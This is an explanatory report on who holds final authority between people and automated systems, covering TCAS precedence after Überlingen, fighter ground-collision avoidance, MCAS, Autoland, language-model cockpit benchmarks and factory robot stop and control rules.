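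The final-authority rule worked as written, in that someone with the authority to choose did so, but it didn't help him choose well. He couldn't see that the Boeing's crew had just received the opposite order, although anyone who knew how TCAS coordinates its orders would have thought it very likely. The controller didn't know about either TCAS order. For this kind of decision, having a convention that both crews know is more useful than being in charge, just as it matters more that drivers all use the same side of the road than which side they use.

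### Which order prevails now

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 1995 rule, *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances*, already allowed American pilots to leave a clearance to follow a resolution advisory, even without an emergency. It didn't require them to do so, so one crew could follow its advisory while another kept to its clearance.

Three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to obey TCAS resolution advisories, whether a controller's contrary instruction came before, during or after the advisory. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. ICAO's operating procedures now require pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. According to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*,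 a page on the pilots' training site Code7700, this brought ICAO into line with what American-trained crews had been doing all along. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, described the exception as covering fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground.

The order of precedence is now fairly clear. A controller's instruction overrides the flight plan, and a TCAS resolution advisory overrides the controller. The captain may refuse the advisory only if following it would be more dangerous. A machine's instruction therefore takes precedence over a human's for one narrow function and perhaps half a minute, but the captain remains responsible throughout. ICAO's rules of the air expressly keep the pilot responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, including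 manoeuvres based on these advisories.

Giving TCAS orders precedence works only if the controller knows about the order and stops giving other instructions. Under ICAO's procedures, controllers are not to interfere once a pilot has reported a TCAS order. But the frequency was busy, so the Boeing's crew could not report theirs until 23 seconds after receiving it. Both pilots then began speaking at once, while the Airbus crew was calling on the other frequency. The controller said later that he hadn't noticed the message. The BFU recommended that aircraft send these orders to the ground automatically, so that controllers would not depend on a radio call to learn of them.

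### Flying with fewer pilots

When TCAS first announced traffic, only the captain was at the Boeing's controls, because the copilot had handed over twelve seconds earlier to go to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit. The captain reacted correctly by himself within about two seconds of the order to descend, while the Tupolev, with five people in its cockpit, flew the wrong way. That contrast could support an argument for smaller crews. On the ground, however, one controller was doing the work of two, with nobody beside him to notice the converging aircraft or answer the other radio, and the investigators listed that staffing among the systemic causes.

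Manufacturers have proposed reducing airliner crews in stages. The first, called extended minimum-crew operations, would leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns sleeping, and this change would let two pilots cover some of those flights. The second, single-pilot operations, would have one pilot fly the aircraft from take-off to landing. Both would rely on more automation, and possibly on help from the ground, to do the second pilot's work.

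The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the EU, commissioned a study of both ideas and published the results in 2025. The study concluded that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations were as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The risks it identified included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of cross-checking between pilots, and the grogginess of a colleague who has just woken up. A lone pilot also can't go to the lavatory without leaving the controls unattended. Most of these problems would get worse with one pilot for the whole flight. The finding left Europe's two-pilot practice for airliners in place. But it was based on a lack of evidence, so an aircraft that could reliably detect an incapacitated pilot and then fly and land itself would reopen the question.

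Command is also a problem when the captain is the one asleep, because ICAO's wording still makes the captain responsible. Captains on long flights already rest while others fly, but they leave two pilots in the cockpit who can question each other. If only one pilot is there, the captain has to wake up, understand the problem and decide, which may take minutes longer than the time test allows. Until then, the copilot has only the automation for help.

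### EASA's levels of AI

EASA has a separate scheme for machines that might take on more of that partner's role. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning classifies AI systems by how they share work with the user, and states how much authority the user keeps at each level.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and interpret information | Full |
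| 1B | Helps the human decide | Full |
| 2A | Carries out tasks that the human directs or supervises | Full |
| 2B | Shares a goal with the human and takes some decisions itself | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, alerting the human when needed | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without human supervision | None |

The step from level 2A to level 2B matters most for the pilot in command, because at 2B the human no longer has full authority. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed guidance for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covered levels 1 and 2 and left level 3 for later.

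EASA's scheme applies only to AI, so it leaves out the A320's bank limit, which is ordinary software. The pilot of this decades-old design can't override the limit in normal operation, and so has less authority over that function than EASA's level 2A would leave. The levels show what EASA is prepared to consider for a new technology, but they don't list who has the final say in existing cockpits.

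*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system close to level 1. It estimated a pilot's mental workload from a sensor measuring blood flow in the brain, and a language model chose whether to give guidance as text, speech or a pointing "ghost hand". Eight licensed pilots tried it on a preflight checklist in virtual reality. With it, they finished sooner and spent more of the time at a suitable workload than under the comparison conditions. Three aviation experts who advised on the design all wanted a safety assistant and rejected a rigid command structure. A trial with eight pilots and a parked aircraft gives little idea of how such a system would perform in an emergency.

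### Language models as the monitoring pilot

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, tested emergencies, though without real pilots. They gave twelve language models a simulated cockpit and tools for reading its instruments and operating its switches. The 73 tasks covered two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180, and included engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that wouldn't extend.

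Airline crews divide their work between a pilot flying, who controls the flight path, and a pilot monitoring, who watches the systems, points out deviations and handles other tasks. The researchers gave the model the monitoring role, so it could diagnose a fault and operate the fuel selector but not steer. The human in the flying role was imaginary. Each task opened with an instruction written as if by that pilot, who took no further part.

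A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal in the aircraft's handbook procedure and broke none of its safety rules. A violation still counted even if the model later put the switch back. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs, and the weakest in 12.3%. Each model tried each task three times, and the best one succeeded all three times on 53.4% of the tasks. The 53.4% figure is more useful for a safety procedure, because a captain needs to know what the assistant will do each time.

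Outright dangerous behaviour was less common than unfinished work. In about two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved the critical outcomes, such as restarting an engine, but left other required steps undone. GPT-5.6-sol broke no safety rule in 97.3% of its runs. Some of the remaining errors were serious. One model read an active electrical-fire warning, decided it was left over from a fire already put out, and acted on that belief. Others gave reasons that were sensible for aircraft in general but wrong for the specific aircraft.

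The test was harsh in one respect, because the models had to work from memory without the emergency checklist. Real pilots carry the handbook and memorise only the most urgent steps. With the checklist, the models might have skipped fewer steps, but Yuan and colleagues also found them omitting steps they had carried out in other runs of the same task.

The division of roles protects the human's authority less than it appears to. A monitoring pilot who shuts down the wrong engine of a twin-engine aircraft changes the flight path, even if the other pilot is holding the controls. In a real crew, the pilot flying can say "stop" or check the lever before the other moves it. The simulated cockpit carried out every valid command immediately, including unsafe ones, and did not warn the model when it broke a safety rule. An aircraft built that way would need a rule about which switches the model may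 move without asking, and the captain would need enough time to refuse when it does ask.

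## When should the machine be able to override the human?

The US Air Force lets a computer take control of a fighter jet without asking when the pilot has passed out. Fighter pilots sometimes pass out because a hard turn drains blood from the brain. An assistant that waits for the captain's refusal can't help then, because the pilot can't respond and a fast jet with its nose down may have only seconds before it crashes.

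### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Pilots can fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, these crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

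The system combines satellite positioning with digital terrain maps, as Air & Space Forces Magazine described it during testing. The computer continually predicts the aircraft's path if it were to start a recovery immediately, rolling the wings level and pulling up at about 5 g. It does not intervene while that recovery would still clear the ground with a small margin. When the margin is about to disappear, the computer takes control, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

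The system acts this late on purpose, because fighter pilots often fly low and dive at targets, and they would soon switch off a system that took the controls whenever the ground looked close. The designers therefore ranked preventing a collision below doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way. Defence Blog notes that the system needs no action from the pilot, so it can recover the aircraft even if the pilot is unconscious. A conscious pilot can cancel a recovery with a paddle switch on the control stick.

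The test team flew 141 hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, finishing over Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada. The system entered service on F-16s in 2014. On 5 May 2016, a foreign student training in Arizona blacked out in a hard turn. His instructor, in another jet, radioed him to recover, but he could not respond. The system rolled his aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that he later met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system.

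The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm gave a higher figure in December 2026, 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). She was announcing a contract to fit the system to Israel's F-16s, so the company had a reason to quote the larger number.

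Either way, counting a save means judging that the pilot wouldn't have pulled up in time, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious and harder when the pilot was just late. The tallies also leave out any recoveries the system flew unnecessarily. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents is an estimate, and a dozen saves can't confirm it.

### Checking the commands instead of the controller

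Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor watches a more complex controller and restricts or replaces its commands when a safety limit is near. The controller can be a human, or a neural network that nobody knows how to check completely. Engineers have to show that the monitor detects danger early enough and that the backup manoeuvre works from that point, but they don't have to prove that the controller always behaves well. A sensor that stops a robot arm when a worker comes close does a similar job in a factory.

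The F-16 system switches completely from one controller to the other. That suits a last-second rescue, but not a pilot who needs to fly close to a limit for several minutes, for instance along the edge of closed airspace, because each approach to the limit could trigger a full recovery. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes over gradually instead.

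### How Guardrails shares the controls

Guardrails needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a set of limits and a backup manoeuvre. In the flight tests, the backup was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary ahead. Because the turn is level, it also keeps the aircraft off any floor or ceiling.

Being on the right side of a boundary isn't enough to be safe. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 200 m/s straight towards an invisible fence, and its backup is a turn with 60° of bank. The radius of that turn is:

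radius = speed² ÷ (g × tan(bank angle)) = 200² ÷ (9.81 × 1.73) ≈ 2,350 m

An aircraft 2,000 m from the fence hasn't broken any rule yet, but it will, because it can no longer turn in time. The safe set contains only the states (position, altitude, bank, pitch and so on) from which the aircraft could begin the backup manoeuvre now and complete the turn without breaking any limit. Throughout the flight, the computer checks this by repeatedly simulating the manoeuvre from the current state. The smallest margin along the simulated path is the aircraft's margin of safety, and when it is zero, the aircraft is at the edge of the safe set.

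A number called λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1, then divides the controls:

u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Here u is the command that the aircraft actually receives. At λ = 0 the pilot has full control, and at λ = 1 only the backup command counts. Singletary and colleagues made λ rise smoothly as the margin shrinks:

λ = e^(−β × margin)

The constant β sets how close to the limit the takeover happens. When the margin is zero or negative, λ is 1.

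To see the effect, take the aircraft above, with an invented β of 0.002 per metre. It is 3,000 m from the fence, so its margin is 3,000 − 2,350 = 650 m and λ is e^(−1.3), or 0.27. The pilot is rolling left at 10° per second, while the backup manoeuvre calls for a roll to the right at 20° per second. Counting right as positive:

u = 0.73 × (−10) + 0.27 × 20 = −1.9° per second

The aircraft still rolls left, but only slowly. If we ignore the time it takes to roll into its turn, the same two commands give very different results at other distances.

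| Distance to fence | Margin | λ | Roll the aircraft receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 m | 7,650 m | 0.00 | 10.0°/s left |
| 3,000 m | 650 m | 0.27 | 1.9°/s left |
| 2,500 m | 150 m | 0.74 | 12.2°/s right |
| 2,350 m | 0 m | 1.00 | 20.0°/s right |

The mathematical guarantee depends on the last row. At the edge of the safe set, the aircraft receives only the backup command, and the edge is defined so that this command keeps the aircraft inside. The proof applies to the real aircraft only as far as the model is accurate, and the model used in these tests treated the aircraft as a point and left out the wind.

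### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

In September 2024 the team tested Guardrails at Edwards Air Force Base in California on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for trying out flight software. They ran fourteen scenarios over five flights, and the human pilot was often instructed to break the limits.

In one test the load factor limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand much more. The measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the software capped only the command, and the real aircraft did not respond exactly as its model did. In another test, the pilot flew at an invisible fence and then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll into it. With λ close to 1, the aircraft kept flying along the fence. The longest trial combined a fence, an altitude floor and load limits. The pilot tried repeatedly to break them for ten minutes, and the aircraft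 stayed out of the closed airspace and above the floor throughout.

In the altitude test, which had a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet, leaving the pilot some authority made the aircraft bob up and down while the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. The aircraft stayed between the limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some influence. As the aircraft neared the floor, λ rose and the backup command pushed the aircraft away. That lowered λ, which gave the pilot enough control to push the aircraft back down. A steeper rise in λ would have damped the motion by taking more control from the pilot. Singletary and colleagues decided against it because they gave priority to the pilot's authority near the limit.

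The team reports complete success on all fourteen test points, which is fair if one ignores the small excesses of load. They also found that Guardrails began to act further from the altitude floor than necessary, and that the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary heads a company that is turning this research into products, so an independent trial would be useful. These flights also had a human at the controls, so one of the system's advertised uses, checking AI pilots, remains untested on this aircraft.

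The pilots tried to break the limits, but nobody gave the computer false information. If the altitude reading had been wrong, λ would have risen at the wrong moment and the computer would have flown a manoeuvre that suited the false altitude rather than the real one.

### When the assistance is the danger

*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) studies a filter that limits the machine's contribution instead of the pilot's. In a simulation, a pilot tried to make an F-16's nose follow a changing target while an assistance system added its own command to the pilot's. The filter reduced any assistance that would push the pilot's workload outside an acceptable band. The paper calculates workload from the size and rate of change of the pilot's command.

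An earlier filter by the same researchers calculated the acceptable band from the aircraft's actual motion. This method fails because faulty assistance disturbs that motion, which shifts the band and permits more of the faulty assistance.

Their new filter calculates the band from a second simulation, in which the same pilot flies the same task without assistance. A fault in the assistance can't affect that simulation, so it can't move the band. The filter also limits how far the real aircraft may stray from the unassisted one. Switching the assistance off always satisfies both rules, so the computer always has a permitted action.

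The researchers tested normal assistance and four faults. The table shows the change in tracking error compared with a pilot flying alone, so a negative figure is an improvement.

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifts steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

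The filter removed most of the harm, but also more than half of the benefit of assistance that was working properly. A designer would have to decide whether faults are common or serious enough to justify that loss. The test also differed considerably from a real cockpit, because the "pilot" was an equation and the filter required the pilot's goal in advance. That goal is available in a tracking exercise, but it would be harder to determine if the pilot suddenly swerved to avoid a bird.

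### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air-data units began to send bursts of false readings. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, including false ones for flying too slowly and too fast. About two minutes later the nose dropped sharply because the flight-control computers reacted as though the wing were about to stall. The angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was about 2°, but the computers had received a false figure of about 50°.

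The aircraft had three sensors for this angle, and the software compared them. When one reading jumped, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Australian investigators found that if a second false spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could treat it as valid. The computers then commanded the elevator, the movable tail surface that pitches the aircraft, to move 10° in the nose-down direction. The stall protection, one of the aircraft's envelope limits, contributed 4°, and a separate function to stop the nose from rising contributed 6°.

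The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, and after a delay the aircraft responded. It had pitched down by 8.4° and lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less violently. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, on Australia's west coast. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, twelve of them seriously. Many were injured when the drop threw them against the ceiling.

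Airbus rewrote the software that processed the angle-of-attack data. The investigators knew of no other case of this flaw causing a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the related A340s. That is a good record for the protection, and it probably understates the benefit, because investigators write long reports about overrides that injure people, while nobody recorded some of the stalls the protection probably prevented. The record for Auto GCAS is biased the other way, since its supporters count the rescues.

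### MCAS on the 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) failed far more seriously. The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, so they tended to lift the nose when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It activated only in manual flight with the wing flaps up.

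An early version of MCAS needed two signs of danger, a high angle of attack and a high load factor, and could tilt the tail by at most 0.6°. Boeing later extended MCAS to slower flight, where it no longer needed a high load factor and could tilt the tail by up to 2.5° at a time. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Pilots could counter its command with the electric trim switches, which also tilt the tail, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they stopped. Two full commands with no correction in between were enough to push the tail to about its nose-down limit.

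On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21° too high, and the MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times. He then gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to keep up, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, turned off the electric trim with a pair of cutout switches and completed the flight. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so neither crew knew it existed.

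Pilots had heard of MCAS by 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. Its left sensor jumped to 74.5° while the right one showed about 15°. The first MCAS command moved the tail from 4.6 units to 2.1 (a unit is one degree, and lower means more nose-down). The pilots brought it back only to 2.4, and the second command took it to 0.4. They trimmed again, to 2.3, and used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but also their own electric trim. The aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the air load on the tail. They appear from the flight data to have switched the electric trim back on. MCAS then moved the tail from 2.3 to 1.0, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

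Uzun and Yildiz correctly attribute the MCAS failures to a fixed division of authority combined with faulty sensor data. They leave out Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise a runaway tail and deal with it within seconds, which made that division look acceptable. The crews on the accident flights also had to handle a shaking control column and false speed and altitude warnings. In terms of the time test, Boeing far underestimated the time pilots would need to notice and understand the problem.

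The US regulator cleared a redesigned version of MCAS in November 2020. The new version compares the readings from both sensors and shuts itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5°. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the tail further than pilots can counteract with the control column alone. Pilots also have to practise for it in a simulator.

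### Emergency autoland

Autoland, a system for small aircraft from the American navigation equipment maker Garmin, takes far more control from the pilot than MCAS did, but usually when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it starts itself when the pilot stops responding. It then picks an airport, flies there, talks to air traffic control in a synthetic voice and lands. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that more than 15 models of aircraft now carry it.

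A 2023 crash shows the danger it addresses. A business jet lost cabin pressure, flew on over Washington with nobody answering the radio, and crashed. FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Crash That Prompted Panic, Killed 4* reports that US investigators concluded lack of oxygen had probably incapacitated everyone on board. No air traffic controller or fighter pilot could have helped them.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged, sent controllers a message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. Neither of the two pilots on board was incapacitated, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025). FLYING's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that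 the system started by itself and that the pilots chose to monitor it because flying conditions were complex. In AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the operator calls leaving the system on a "conservative judgment".

Autoland has landed an aircraft after a real failure, but on this evidence it hasn't yet rescued an incapacitated pilot. The account of what the pilots decided comes from their employer, which has an interest in showing that they acted sensibly. When SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* appeared, the Federal Aviation Administration had published only the basic facts of the landing and was still investigating.

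### What separates the rescues from the crashes

Auto GCAS and MCAS both moved the controls without asking, and both left the pilot a way to stop them. Their different results have more to do with what happens when the computer is wrong. An unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS points the aircraft at the sky, which usually does no worse than annoy the pilot (though it could be dangerous in close formation or under fire). An unnecessary MCAS command pointed an airliner at the ground shortly after take-off. A rough test for any override is:

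chance the danger is real × harm prevented > chance it is false × harm caused

Designers have to apply this test to the moments when the system will act. Stalls are rare in airliners, so when a single sensor suddenly reports an extreme angle of attack, a broken sensor is a more likely explanation than a stall. The designers of MCAS could have made the system much more likely to be right when it acted by having it check the second sensor. Qantas 72 shows that extra sensors aren't enough, because the software also has to handle disagreements between them correctly.

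The total amount of control also matters more than the size of each command. Auto GCAS flies one recovery and returns control to the pilot. MCAS had a limit on each command but not on their total, so the pilots had to counter every one. By contrast, the A330's false commands were brief and came at 37,000 feet, where the captain had room to recover.

A way to cancel the system's action helps only if the pilot knows about it, can use it in time and still has a flyable aircraft afterwards. The first Lion Air crew met these conditions partly by luck. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches, but using them also disabled their own electric trim. An unconscious pilot cannot use a cancel switch, which is a good reason to let Auto GCAS and Autoland act by default, but a conscious pilot who sees that the sensor is wrong needs to be able to override the system.

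Other people also need to know when a machine has intervened. The controller at Überlingen did not know that one had. Near Denver, Autoland broadcast a radio message. It was wrong about the pilots' condition, but controllers learned from it that a computer was flying and could keep other traffic away.

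## Who may start, direct and stop a factory robot?

A robot arm, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop where it is, so factories can let almost anyone stop it but only one person or computer at a time start it. These rules are harder to apply when somebody has to work beside a robot that still has power, when the robot drives around the building, or when it needs power to stay upright.

The integrator, the company that combines a robot with its tools, conveyors and safeguards, decides how fast the robot may move and what will stop it. The employer decides who may go near it. A technician who works on the robot has limited control over it during the job.

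### Entering a robot cell

A robot cell consists of the robot, the machines around it and the safeguarded space they occupy. Many cells have a fence, but light curtains, scanners or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead, according to *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, a guide from the robot maker Universal Robots.

Suppose a welding robot in a fenced cell keeps missing a seam, and a technician has to go in and correct its path. The robot needs power because the technician moves it from point to point to record the new positions.

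Before going in, the technician turns the mode selector from automatic to manual and takes the key. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary of the current robot standard by the American standards body ANSI, describes a selector that locks in each position, with only one mode allowed per position. Taking the key prevents a colleague from switching the robot back to automatic while the technician is inside. The standard also accepts access codes in place of a key, but a code that several colleagues know gives less protection than a key the technician carries.

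In manual mode, a robot moves at no more than 250 mm per second, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote mainly for its inspectors. At that speed, the robot takes two seconds to cover half a metre, which may be long enough for a technician to step away. But some of the safeguards that work in automatic mode may be inactive in manual mode.

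The technician directs the robot with a portable control unit called a teach pendant. While the pendant has control, a rule called single point of control applies. OSHA defines it as the ability to operate a robot so that only one source can start its motion and no other source can override that one. The rule prevents someone else, such as an engineer in an office, from starting the robot without knowing that anyone is in the cell.

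On robots made by ABB, a control station must log in, register and obtain "write access" before it can start motion or change the program. ABB's *Control Station Write Access* tells developers to release this access once the station has finished. Write access prevents two stations from giving conflicting orders, but it wouldn't stop the office engineer from obtaining it first and starting the robot with the technician inside. The 2011 edition of the international robot standard dealt with this by giving precedence to the person on the spot. While a local pendant controlled a robot, no other source could start the robot or take that control away.

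The pendant also has a three-position enabling device, a switch that the technician must hold halfway in for the robot to move. The robot stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder, as a startled or injured person may do. In one accident that OSHA describes, a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker, possibly because the worker had no such switch. The switch is less help to a second person in the cell, because it responds only to the holder's grip.

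Lockout gives better protection when the job doesn't need power, such as replacing a motor. The technician shuts the robot down, disconnects its energy sources and puts a personal padlock on each disconnecting switch, then tries to start the robot to confirm that it can't move. The technician also has to deal with energy stored in springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders, and an arm may drop if its hydraulic system loses pressure. A padlock on the power switch would have prevented another of OSHA's cases, in which a worker accidentally tripped the switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand.

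After the technician has finished and left the cell, somebody presses a reset button outside it, from a place where the whole interior is visible. The reset allows the robot to start, but the operator must still give a separate start command. This prevents the robot from restarting as soon as an obstacle to its program disappears. OSHA gives the example of a worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent its signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker.

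### The death of Regina Elsea

On 18 June 2016 an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, and her colleagues went into a robot station to clear a sensor fault without locking out the machinery. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her, and she died of her injuries. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the federal lockout rule and causing her death.

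From the gate, a robot waiting for a sensor signal looks just like one without power. Lockout would have prevented the restart whatever triggered it, so nobody would have had to guess whether the robot had power. But lockout takes time, and a sensor fault may take only a minute to clear. OSHA lists time pressure as a source of robot hazards because people in a hurry skip steps. Integrators can reduce the temptation to skip lockout by putting sensors where workers can reach them from outside the cell.

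Studies in Sweden and Japan found that many robot accidents happen during installation, testing, programming and maintenance rather than in normal operation. This is to be expected if fences work, since they keep operators out but technicians have to go inside. OSHA's account of these studies gives no accident rates for the different jobs, so it doesn't show how much more dangerous an hour of maintenance is than an hour of production.

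### Which command prevails?

A robot normally follows its task program. Three kinds of stop can interrupt it, and the table lists them with the lowest precedence first.

| Command | Who or what gives it | Effect | How motion resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task program | A programmer, in advance | The robot does its job | |
| Normal stop | An operator or the line's control system | The robot halts its program | An ordinary start command |
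| Protective stop | Usually a safeguard, such as a light curtain | Hazardous motion stops | A reset and a start command, or automatically if sensors confirm that nobody is inside |
| Emergency stop | Anyone who presses the button | Hazardous motion stops, whatever the mode | Somebody releases the button, resets the system and gives a start command |

When commands conflict, stopping takes precedence. If somebody is standing in the light curtain, the robot stays still, even if the program's next step is a weld and an operator presses "start". A technician in manual mode may be allowed to suspend the light curtain, but not the emergency stop, which must work in every mode.

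The emergency stop has the highest precedence, but it isn't the main protection. It depends on a person noticing the danger and reaching the button in time, and the time test gave a poor result. Fryman, in *Machinery Safeguarding Design*, argues that the circuit for an automatic safety stop must be more reliable than the emergency-stop circuit. A person who walks through a broken light curtain may not recognise the danger or know that the sensor has failed, and so may have no reason to press the button.

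Stops also differ in what they do with the power. Electrical standards define three categories:

- In Category 0, the control system cuts the power to the motors immediately.
- In Category 1, the robot uses its motors to brake and loses power once it has stopped.
- In Category 2, the robot stops but the motors keep their power.

An emergency stop must be Category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits a protective stop in a cell where people come and go, because the robot can resume quickly. During a Category 2 stop, the control system must check that the robot stays still and stop it immediately if it moves.

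### What changed in 2025

The International Organization for Standardization sets the standard for these arrangements in ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its integration into a working cell. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the current edition as the first major revision since 2011, after nearly eight years of work. IDEC, which makes safety switches, reports in *ISO 10218 Updates* that Part 2 has three times as many pages as before. Much of the added text spells out what readers of the old edition had to infer.

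Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". It describes only applications as collaborative, where an application includes the robot and its tool, workpiece, program and supporting equipment. An arm too weak to hurt anybody by itself can still be dangerous if the integrator fits a blade to it. This edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, which matter for command because an intruder who can change a robot's safety settings can remove the limits that everyone in the cell relies on.

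IDEC lists a clause on local control, remote control and single point of control among the additions to the standard. This clause, 5.3.5, is part of the rules for integrating a robot cell, and separate clauses cover single point of control and remote control as control functions. The integrator therefore has to consider who controls the whole cell as well as each robot in it. A technician holding a welding robot's pendant gains little from sole control of the arm if a distant computer can still start the conveyor next to it. The standard also lists remote interventions as a topic for the instruction handbook, which is useful when a supplier logs in from another country to fix a fault.

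Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class 1 is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their control systems have to meet less strict requirements, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm. This supports the view that design can reduce the need for control, but the firm expects most industrial robots to fall into Class 2, where the usual requirements apply.

### How close may a person come?

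Some cells have no fence. In one arrangement, called speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops as they approach. The integrator has to work out the protective separation distance, the gap at which the robot must begin to stop:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + b + C + Z

The terms are:

- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches, usually taken as 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.
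- t_r is the time that the sensor and controller need before braking begins.
- t_s is the time that braking takes.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- b is the distance that the robot travels while braking.
- C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the area before the sensor detects it.
- Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The formula comes from a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into the 2025 standard, where Annex L covers the separation distance. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard and uses this method has to follow it.

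Take the robot arm from the time test, which moves at 1 m/s, begins to brake after 0.1 seconds and stops 0.3 seconds later. It travels 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m during braking. With invented allowances of 0.20 m for C and 0.11 m for Z, the distance is:

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.11 = 1.20 m

A sensor set to 0.5 m was enough in the earlier example because the worker stood still. More than half of the 1.20 m allows for the distance the worker walks. The next table assumes the robot brakes equally hard at every speed.

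| Robot's speed | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot moves during braking | Allowances | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.31 m | 0.80 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.31 m | 1.20 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 0.31 m | 2.23 m |

A company could instead station a supervisor with a stop button beside the cell. If t_r is the supervisor's 0.9 seconds from the time test and the robot moves at 1 m/s, the separation distance becomes 3.28 m, which is too far for a person and a robot to share a workbench. The sensor allows close work by replacing the supervisor's decision with one the integrator made months earlier, when choosing the numbers in the formula.

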